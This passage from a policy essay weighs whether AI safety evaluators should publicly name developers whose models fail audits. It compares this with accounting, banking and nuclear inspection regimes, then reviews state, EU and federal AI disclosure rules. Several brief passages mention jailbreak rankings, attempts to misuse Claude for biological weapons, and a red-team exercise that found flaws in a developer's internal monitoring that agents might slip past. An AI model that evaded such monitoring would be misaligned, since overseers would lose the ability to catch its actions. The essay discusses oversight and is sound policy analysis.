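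In that report, Anthropic also had to decide whether to name the people behind five cases of worrying biological research. It withheld their institutions, countries and techniques because it feared that exposure could harm legitimate research, as Leong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. Scientists whose intentions are uncertain have a stronger claim to anonymity than a company whose product has failed a test, because naming them could ruin someone who has done nothing wrong.

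When anyone can download a model, its developer can't recall existing copies, so a repair period protects nobody who runs the old version. But a person with a copy can often retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a ranking of its resistance to jailbreaks is less useful to a determined attacker. The ranking is more useful to businesses that install the model. Kolter argues that anyone hosting such a model needs to know how it behaves by default, and they can add their own filters only if somebody tells them the model needs them.

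Nobody has published evidence on whether attempts to misuse Grok or Gemini rose after 29 July. Google and xAI could check their usage records, and a rise in attempts from new accounts in the following weeks would be the best evidence yet for keeping firms anonymous. Without that evidence, the case against naming depends on a plausible mechanism with a small estimated effect. The case for naming is also incomplete, because the benefit depends partly on firms making repairs, and neither company has publicly linked a repair to the ranking.

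Publishers can name the firm and still give attackers less help. They can confirm repairs before releasing a verdict and leave out which subject is weakest. They can also replace exact prices with broad bands, such as "under $1,000" and "over $10,000". Grok and Gemini would then both fall in the lower band, so an attacker couldn't use the prices to choose where to start, but a government buyer would still see that two of the four models were far easier to break.

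## Whether confidential findings change what firms do

An evaluator who worries that publishing a finding would help attackers can send it only to the developer and hope the developer acts on it. Raji and Buolamwini doubted that firms would fix much without outside pressure, and the record of AI audits is too short to show whether they were right. For decades, American regulators have withheld some of their findings about accounting firms, banks and nuclear power plants, and there is some evidence of how those firms responded to the confidential criticism.

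### Twelve months to fix it

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, every year if a firm has at least 100 such clients and at least every three years if it has fewer. By law it must publish a report on each inspection.

Part I of each report is public from the start. It describes individual audits in which the firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence. It names the audit firm but has traditionally left out the company, a choice the board made in its early days, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*.

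Part II covers the firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks meant to make all its audits reliable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the board may not publish a criticism in Part II if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes the process. The firm submits evidence of its fixes, the board's staff assess them, and the board decides on each criticism separately. If the board finds a fix inadequate, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, for a review. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the board publishes the criticism.

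The staff ask whether the firm made a change, whether the change addresses the criticism, whether its design is sound, how much of it was in place by the deadline and whether it works. They expect more when a criticism recurs, and training sessions or internal messages alone may not be enough. But a firm can pass without having solved the problem, because the board looks for good faith and reasonable progress, and accepts some plans that run past the deadline. A criticism that stays secret therefore shows that the board was satisfied, but the problem may remain.

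Gender Shades used publicity to prompt repairs, and the workplace-safety agency used press releases to punish violations it had already found. The accounting board publishes its confidential findings only if a firm does too little to fix them by a deadline. Coordinated disclosure in software also sets a deadline, but the researcher usually publishes the flaw even if the vendor has fixed it. An accounting firm that makes its repairs in time avoids publication, so it has a stronger reason than a software vendor to hurry.

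The board sends the full report, including the secret part, to the SEC and to the state boards that license the firm, if they agree to follow the confidentiality rules, according to IAS Plus, an accounting news site. The firm may also tell its clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor, about the secret part.

### Deloitte in 2011

In October 2011 the board carried out its threat against a Big Four accounting firm for the first time, publishing weaknesses in Deloitte & Touche's quality control that its inspectors had found during their 2007 inspection. The board had left these findings out of its 2008 report, according to Compliance Week. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reported that Deloitte had repeatedly failed to support the assumptions in audits the inspectors examined. The board saw "cause for concern" in the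 firm's controls and suggested that the firm's culture might be partly responsible.

Deloitte's 12 months had run out in 2009, so the public learned of the criticisms about two years later than it could have. According to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, publication means that a firm made too little progress in its 12 months, but it doesn't show that the firm is worse than its competitors or has done nothing since.

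Clients reacted in the area the criticisms touched most directly, the auditing of income tax accounts. *The effect of disclosing audit quality control deficiencies on non-audit tax services* (2021) compared Deloitte's audit clients with those of other annually inspected firms. After the release, Deloitte's clients were 17% less likely to buy tax services from their auditor. The effect was stronger among clients that had complex tax planning or paid their auditors more for other services.

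Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, studied audit firms' market share and found no evidence that clients reacted to the release of Part II. Firms criticized for their audit work had already lost share after Part I came out, and firms criticized for their management lost it after the 12 months allowed for fixing the problems but before the board published those criticisms.

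Clients seem to have known what was in the secret part, likely through their audit committees. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they valued frank discussion with their auditors about quality control findings and fixes, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. If so, the customers best placed to act on the findings knew about them even though the public did not.

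### Whether the accounting firms improved

Losing clients hurts a firm financially but doesn't show that its audits improved. The board also publicly censured Deloitte in 2007. Over the next three years the firm found it harder to keep and attract clients, but the usual measures showed little or no difference in quality between its audits and those of the other Big Four firms, before or after the censure.

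The results for Part II are more encouraging. *No news is bad news* (Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau, 2018) studied the annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015, measuring changes from the earliest date on which the board could have published. After that date the firms' audit fees eventually fell, while their clients' financial reports improved on two measures, unusual accounting adjustments and later corrections. The releases came one to four years later than expected, so the threat of publication may have caused some of these changes before anything was published. But the study has no unthreatened large firms for comparison, because every large firm faced the same threat.

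Deloitte's record suggests that it fixed the fault, but not in time. Drake, Goldman and Lusch (2016), in *Do Income Tax-Related Deficiencies in Publicly Disclosed PCAOB Part II Reports*, found that Deloitte's clients began setting aside more money for tax benefits they might never receive. Their figures later became similar to those of other large firms' clients. In a statement quoted by Accounting Today, Deloitte later said that the board had found its fixes after the 2008 and 2010 inspections satisfactory.

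The best evidence on individual audits comes from Daniel Aobdia, an accounting professor who worked at the board for two years and analysed its inspection data. When inspectors criticised an audit, the firm spent more time on its later audits of that client and did them better, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*. The public usually couldn't tell which client was involved, so the firm acted without outside pressure over that client.

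Firms also have money at stake. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* uses the board's records of firm-wide faults and finds that these faults are associated with worse audits, and that leaving them unrepaired harms quality. Larger firms with more organisational faults also spent more hours on each audit and earned lower fees per hour, so repairing the faults well might partly pay for itself. Published criticism can be expensive too. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research showing that reports of deficient audits lead to more lawsuits against the auditor, once an event such as a bankruptcy gives investors grounds to sue.

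Some small firms responded by giving up their registration with the board, which they need to audit listed companies. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017), which covers 158 releases between 2004 and 2012, found that the number of quality control faults in a published Part II affected whether firms inspected every three years deregistered.

### How the threat weakens

Audit firms inspected every three years seem to work harder when they expect an inspection. Abbott and Buslepp (2021), in *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process*, found that these firms put more effort into their audits in inspection years and less in the years between. The study also found some evidence that firms learned to do this after the first round of inspections.

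Large firms are inspected every year, but some got used to having their faults published. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that the board released quality control criticisms of both firms for four years in a row, and that the latest batch included nine other firms. In January 2019 the board published two years of criticisms of KPMG together. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits* reports that it had also exposed faults at PwC and Ernst & Young. Clients therefore could not choose a Big Four auditor with a clean record.

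KPMG tried to improve its inspection results by obtaining leaked confidential information about the inspections. In *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues used trial transcripts to identify the audits involved. More clients left after the scandal became public in 2017. Clients had plenty of reasons to leave a firm caught cheating, so this is poor evidence about the effect of ordinary criticism.

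The most recent results raise a doubt about the board. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they checked in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the chance that luck explains the overall fall from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the overall 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

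That calculation doesn't show whether the firms improved or the inspectors became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret. The board dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculative. A change in which audits the inspectors picked could also explain part of the fall.

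The board's staff reported in October 2026 that audit quality had improved across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Four months earlier, the board had proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Because the drafts and challenges are secret, outsiders can't tell whether firms improved or the regulator became more lenient. Congress could ask for this information, and so could audit committees, since firms are free to show them the drafts.

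### Bank ratings and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have a stronger reason for secrecy. In the United States they rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5, on factors such as its capital, its management and its ability to pay depositors on demand. Neither the supervisors nor the bank may publish the rating. If depositors learned that their bank had a poor rating, they might all withdraw their money at once, and such a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

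Supervisors can restrict a bank's growth, block its mergers and order it to change, so they don't depend on publicity. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examines banks that get extra attention from supervisors because they are the largest in their Federal Reserve district. Compared with similar banks elsewhere, these banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Most of what supervisors told them was confidential.

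The same system failed at Silicon Valley Bank. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, along with supervisory letters and ratings that are normally confidential. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had criticised its management of cash needs in late 2021 and of interest rate risk in November 2022. According to the review, supervisors didn't do enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly, and a shift in supervisory policy had made them less assertive. They began work on an enforcement agreement in 2022 but hadn't completed it when the bank collapsed.

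Publishing the ratings earlier might not have helped. Supervisors rated the bank satisfactory until 2022, so for years a published rating would have reassured depositors. After the downgrade, publishing the rating might have started the run sooner. Investors could also have found much of the problem in the bank's accounts, which disclosed large unrealised losses on its bonds. But the accounts didn't show that managers knew about the weaknesses and hadn't fixed them, which investors would have learned from the open findings.

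Since the financial crisis, regulators have published stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In 2009 they released results for the 19 largest American banks by name and told ten of them to raise a combined total of about $75 billion. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short but not by how much. Share prices fell further at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected, so investors learned more from the size of the shortfalls than from which banks had them. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, before its first such test was due in 2024. The tests of that period also assumed falling interest rates, whereas rising rates caused its losses.

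The closest comparison between secrecy and publication comes from a change in the law that has required American bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders since 1989. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) found in *Observing Enforcement* that regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner, although the orders contained more standard wording. Depositors withdrew some of their uninsured money from the banks involved, especially when newspapers covered the order. Troubled banks improved their capital and loans, but failures also came faster.

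Kleymenova and Tomy found that publicity drained deposits, as supervisors feared, but also put pressure on regulators, who knew the public could now see when they were slow. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings that nobody outside the Federal Reserve could see, so no legislator or reporter asked why they were still open.

### Security at nuclear power plants

In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped publishing the details of its security inspections at nuclear plants. The reason for this secrecy is close to the one AI evaluators give, since a published gap in a plant's defences could help someone attack it. The NRC still publishes safety inspection reports, in which it rates each finding's significance from green (very low) through white and yellow to red.

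Since 2006 the commission has released a little more about security, stating in a public letter to the plant's owner whether inspectors found a security problem and whether it was green or something worse. It doesn't describe the problem or, if it was worse than green, give its colour. Neighbours can therefore learn that a named plant had a significant security failure without attackers learning where the weakness is.

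The commission also stages mock attacks on each plant at least every three years and reports only the totals to Congress. It says it makes the owner correct or compensate for any significant weakness before the inspectors leave. Inspectors based at every plant can check later that the repair is still in place, and the commission can fine an owner or shut a reactor.

This is the most complete system of the three on paper, but outsiders have the least evidence that it works. They can't compare repairs at plants with different findings, because the findings are secret. One lapse did become public. In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, which found no evidence for it. In September a New York television station told the NRC that it had video of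 guards asleep, filmed by a colleague. The NRC sent a special inspection team, and Exelon ended its contract with the security company. The NRC had legal powers and staff at the plant, but it had relied on the company to investigate itself.

### What the cases have in common

Confidential findings led to repairs most reliably where inspectors could compel access, set a deadline for the repair, return to check it, and penalize firms that had not made it. The table compares these conditions with what evaluators had in the voluntary frontier audits of 2026.

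| Condition | Accounting board | Bank supervisors | Nuclear regulator | Voluntary frontier audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to inspect | Legal, and firms can't refuse | Legal | Legal, with inspectors on site | Only what the developer agrees to |
| Deadline for repairs | 12 months | Set case by case, and it slipped at Silicon Valley Bank | Before inspectors leave, for serious weaknesses | Usually none, apart from the date of a planned report |
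| Follow-up | Staff check the evidence, and inspectors return | Regular examinations | Resident inspectors and mock attacks | Only if the developer invites the evaluator back |
| Threat | Publication of the criticism, and fines for breaking its rules | Limits on growth, then public orders | Fines, shutdown and a coarse public result | Publication, within the agreed terms |

Bank supervisors and the nuclear regulator back their confidential findings mainly with the threat of legal sanctions, while the accounting board backs Part II of its reports with the threat of publicity. Evaluators can't fine a developer or restrict its growth, so publicity is nearly all they have. An agreement that weakens an evaluator's right to publish therefore reduces its leverage more than it would reduce a regulator's.

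No single condition is enough, either. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had all the legal powers they needed and didn't use them in time. Deloitte and Grant Thornton had a firm deadline, and the board published its criticisms of them, but it continued to criticize both firms.

### What voluntary audits can do

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest to the accounting model. Anthropic knew that METR's objections would be published, so it had a reason to respond beforehand, and METR also reviewed a later report. But the threat of publication got quick results only on easier points, such as wording.

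OpenAI's summer pilot had fewer of the conditions. METR and Redwood could publish only a summary, and they hadn't verified the repairs that OpenAI reported. The company may well have made them. A developer doesn't want its agents to slip past its monitoring, so it has a reason to repair such a flaw even if nobody outside hears about it. The same is probably true of the previously unknown vulnerabilities that one METR researcher found in March during three weeks of attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues call that exercise the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

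When inspectors criticised accounting firms' work for a particular client, the firms did better work for that client, but faults in their firm-wide controls came back year after year. At Silicon Valley Bank, many of the open findings concerned how managers ran the bank. Confidential criticism seems to work best on a specific fault that the firm would want to fix anyway, and worst when the repair means changing how senior people make decisions. For AI, that suggests a private report is often enough to get a jailbreak or a hole in a monitoring system fixed, but is much less likely to change a developer's habit of releasing models before it has finished testing them.

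The timing of audits also matters. Transluce and Apollo Research will each work at OpenAI for a fixed period that the company knows in advance, and Abbott and Buslepp's findings suggest that a firm may behave better only during that period. Continuous access would help, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which would let evaluators see something closer to the firm's usual conduct.

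### Where the comparison fails

An accounting firm can avoid inspection only by giving up its listed clients, whereas a developer could leave METR's pilot quietly and without penalty. Voluntary audits therefore select for firms that expect to look good or can bear the criticism, while compulsory inspections also cover firms that would never volunteer.

Silence is also less informative about an AI developer than about an accounting firm. The public knows that the board inspects Deloitte every year and must publish what Deloitte fails to fix, so an unpublished Part II is some evidence of progress, if the board is doing its job. When nothing is published about a developer, its audit may have gone well, it may have withdrawn partway through, or it may never have been audited. Copying the PCAOB for AI, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would make silence as informative only if the new body could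 require audits as well as oversee the auditors.

Accounting inspectors judge firms against written standards, yet audit professionals complain that many deficiencies are only differences in professional judgement, according to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*. AI evaluators have fewer agreed standards, so a developer could dispute more of their findings, and an accreditor would find it harder to say that a developer had missed its deadline.

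The board's threat works because publishing a criticism of a firm's training or supervision hurts only the firm. An evaluator who has found a way to get weapons advice from a model can't threaten to publish the method, so they can only announce that the named developer missed its deadline. The nuclear regulator's public letters are a precedent for this, since they name a site with a serious weakness but keep the weakness secret.

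The fear of a run is a much better reason to keep bank ratings secret than to keep verdicts on AI developers secret. A bank can fail within two days of bad news because its customers have lent it their money and want it back. Customers who lose confidence in an AI model may cancel their subscriptions, but they can return once the developer has fixed the problem, and the developer has time to argue its case.

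The 12-month period also doesn't suit AI. An audit firm's supervision of its junior staff changes slowly, so clients could still learn something useful in 2011 from a criticism made in 2007. METR's reviews of Anthropic already lagged behind the company's newest models when the reviews were published. A year after a finding, the model it concerned might no longer be on sale. Evaluators would need to set deadlines in weeks, or require the repair before the developer releases its next model or starts using it internally.

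## What the law requires firms and auditors to disclose

In 2026, most of the terms on which evaluators worked came from contracts, but legislators have begun to set some too. Five points in each law matter to a reader outside the firm: what the firm must publish, what it may redact and why, who can read the unredacted version, whether the firm must bring in an outside auditor, and what happens if it doesn't comply.

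Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI. They apply most heavily to a "large frontier developer", which in California and Illinois means a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws address catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping its developer's control. In California and Illinois, the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An audit like Gender Shades would fall outside all three laws.

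### California

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish two kinds of document, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). The frontier AI framework describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, and how it uses third parties to check. The transparency report comes out with each new model and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved.

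The developer writes that summary, which must state how far evaluators were involved but needn't report their conclusions separately. If an evaluator's work formed part of the assessments made under the framework, the results belong in the summary, in the developer's words.

A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not simply to avoid embarrassment. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

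A company that has to justify each redaction can't just call the material "sensitive", as in the frontier audits of 2026, and must at least claim either danger or trade secrecy. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to give a regulator the unredacted original, so no outsider can routinely check the claim. The attorney general could presumably demand the document in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction. SB 53 also doesn't require anything like METR's redaction statements.

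The public learns least about models that a company uses only internally. The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others for purposes other than evaluation. For internal use, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These summaries are exempt from the public records law. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late changes removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

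Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger this duty, because the definition is limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. These reports are also confidential. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated annual summaries of them, which will describe the incidents without identifying the firms.

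A further clause forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company would risk breaking this rule if it announced that outside testers had found nothing serious when they had found a way to get weapons advice from its model. It would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that said nothing about the testers would face much less legal risk under this clause.

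The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give a young industry time to grow. In 2026 California turned to measures on independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help customers find out who is qualified to audit a developer, but it doesn't create a duty to publish what the auditor found, and SB 53 doesn't impose one.

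### New York's two versions

The date of a source matters when checking New York's position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a law that went well beyond California's. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the auditor's summary report with appropriate redactions, and let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read their unredacted safety protocols.

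That version never took effect. Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that put the law in its final form, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it comes into force on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier article with a new one that has no audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the frameworks and transparency reports the new law requires are identical to California's.

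The two states still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has also set up an office with rulemaking power inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office could eventually require more than the statute does, and financial supervisors are used to reading documents that the public can't see.

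Law firms' summaries still disagree about New York's threshold for catastrophic risk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give it as 100 people, but Morrison Foerster, which compared the amended New York law with California's, reports that both use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The figure of 100 probably comes from the repealed version of New York's law.

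### Illinois and the public audit report

Illinois kept the audit requirement that the other two states dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for audits in all three states. The delay gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise.

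The report will be public, and so will a summary. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to put both a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The report has to cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- any material departures, with an explanation and recommendations;
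- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- who carried out the audit, and their conflicts of interest;
- the method, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

This is close to what supporters of publishing the verdict without the evidence have proposed, and it includes the facts about the auditor's method.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

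The Illinois act is weakest on redaction. It lets the developer redact the report about itself on the same grounds as California's law, though the developer must describe and justify each redaction. The act gives the auditor no right to dispute a redaction publicly or to tell readers that a missing passage would change their understanding of the report, and a confidentiality clause could forbid the auditor from doing so. Some evaluators working under voluntary agreements with OpenAI have that right.

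State officials don't get the full report either. The developer sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for the report, they get it "with redactions". The act also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the freedom of information law, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes have one, though no clause sets out how they would get it. The auditor is therefore the only outsider guaranteed to see the full report.

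Two smaller provisions make up for some of this. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, readers can check whether each company on the list has a report. A missing report will be a reason to ask questions in Illinois, whereas a developer's absence from the voluntary audits of 2026 meant little. Those questions may have to wait, though, because the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

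Unlike the accounting board, Illinois also doesn't let a firm keep a criticism secret by fixing the problem within a year.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, both for failing to have the audit done and for failing to publish it. Withholding a very damaging report would probably draw attention to it, even if the company considered the fine cheap. The attorney general would have to sue to collect the money, and the lawsuit would make public that the company had a report it wanted to hide.

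### The European Union

The EU draws a sharper line than any American state between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025. Most of the leading developers signed it. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other means, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

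Signatories to that chapter give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to their safety framework and to a report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Developers have considerable leeway because they can argue that a particular summary isn't necessary. EU citizens may therefore see less information about a model than Californians do, even though their regulator sees more.

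The Code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, normally requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. The evaluators' findings go into the report for the AI Office, and the Code doesn't oblige anyone to publish them.

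The Code is more generous to researchers who test a model after its release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, if they follow certain rules, such as not harvesting users' data and not using what they find to make threats. Researchers must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, a form of coordinated disclosure that can't delay publication by more than 30 working days unless publishing would materially increase the systemic risk. A company can't use that exception just because it would rather keep a finding quiet.

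The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the two figures are close, and both are about 15 times California's maximum. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

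Those powers fill one gap in voluntary auditing, because a developer can be fined for refusing to let experts in. They do much less to inform the public. Officials have to protect the trade secrets they see, and a developer could spend months correcting a serious fault under the AI Office's supervision without customers hearing of it. The public would probably find out when the Commission announced a fine or a restriction.

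EU legislators had already written a more open rule for the largest online platforms in the Digital Services Act. Each platform's yearly audit ends in one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform may remove confidential material from the public report, or passages that would expose security weaknesses, but it must then send regulators the complete report with its reasons for each removal. Illinois requires a public report but no complete copy for the regulator, while the Code requires the regulator's copy but no public report.

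### Washington

At the federal level there are promises and proposals. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump has called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that did not release its auditor's report would break no law, and a customer would have no right to see it.

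The reviews under the administration's unpublished framework for advanced models are also voluntary. Semafor reported that officials briefed a handful of companies, and that people in the industry worried that firms that weren't briefed wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew little about. Officials told the companies they were planning a public event to promote the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The White House did not respond to Semafor's questions about its reasons.

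Four of the five questions have no public answer here. The fifth is easy to answer, since a voluntary scheme has no penalty for staying out. If a named model did badly in such a review, the public would not know the result or the standard the model had missed.

The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress, and Goyal and colleagues note that some federal proposals would require audits of frontier companies. But Congress could easily reduce disclosure. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws regulating AI developers. Illinois lets a company follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's, but only if that rule requires independent audits that are substantially as strict. A federal law that overrode state laws outright could end the Illinois audit report requirement before the first report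 appeared.

### Which laws would reveal a failure

| Instrument | What the firm must publish | Grounds for redaction | Who gets the unredacted version | Outside audit | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody, but the firm must keep it for five years | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
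| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, unless the new office makes further rules | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | As in California | The auditor | Every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office | External evaluators, with exceptions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
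| White House accord | Nothing that a court could enforce | None set in law | Nobody has a legal right to it | Promised | None in law |

Only Illinois would regularly make public that a named frontier developer had failed an audit. The developer's name is on the website where the report appears, and the auditor has to state whether the developer complied. A company would find it hard to justify redacting the finding that it "has not substantially complied", since those words reveal no trade secret and wouldn't help an attacker. It could more easily justify redacting the description of what went wrong.

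However, the Illinois auditor checks only whether a company followed the act and the framework the company wrote for itself. Northfield, the imaginary developer of Alder, a chatbot whose safeguards failed in an afternoon, might promise in its framework to test Alder's biological safeguards before each release and consider the results. If it did both and released Alder anyway, an auditor might well conclude that it had complied. A competitor with a stricter framework and a far safer model could get a worse report for missing one of its own deadlines. Readers who treated the reports as a safety ranking would then choose the less safe chatbot.

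The framework is public, which partly guards against this. Reporters can compare Northfield's modest promises with its competitor's, much as the Future of Life Institute does when it grades companies on their documents.

In California and New York, the public would learn of Northfield's failure only indirectly. If the evaluator tested Alder before release, Northfield's own summary might mention the failure with a phrase such as "external testers identified areas for improvement". If the evaluation came later, Northfield would not have to publish anything new until it substantially modified the model. The failure would become public if the attorney general sued, or if the evaluator announced it, as its contract might allow.

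Under the EU's Code, officials who can compel a repair would learn of the failure. That may protect people better than publicity would, if the AI Office acts promptly. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had done so, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors.

None of these laws prohibits outsiders from naming a firm. FAR.AI and Gray Swan can keep publishing rankings based on models that anyone can use, in Illinois or anywhere else. The laws matter most for findings from inside a company, where evaluators' contracts are most restrictive.

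### When a finding is buried

If a company leaves a serious finding out of its reports, disclosure depends on someone who has read the finding and is willing to report it. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's act, and may not use a contract to stop them from doing so.

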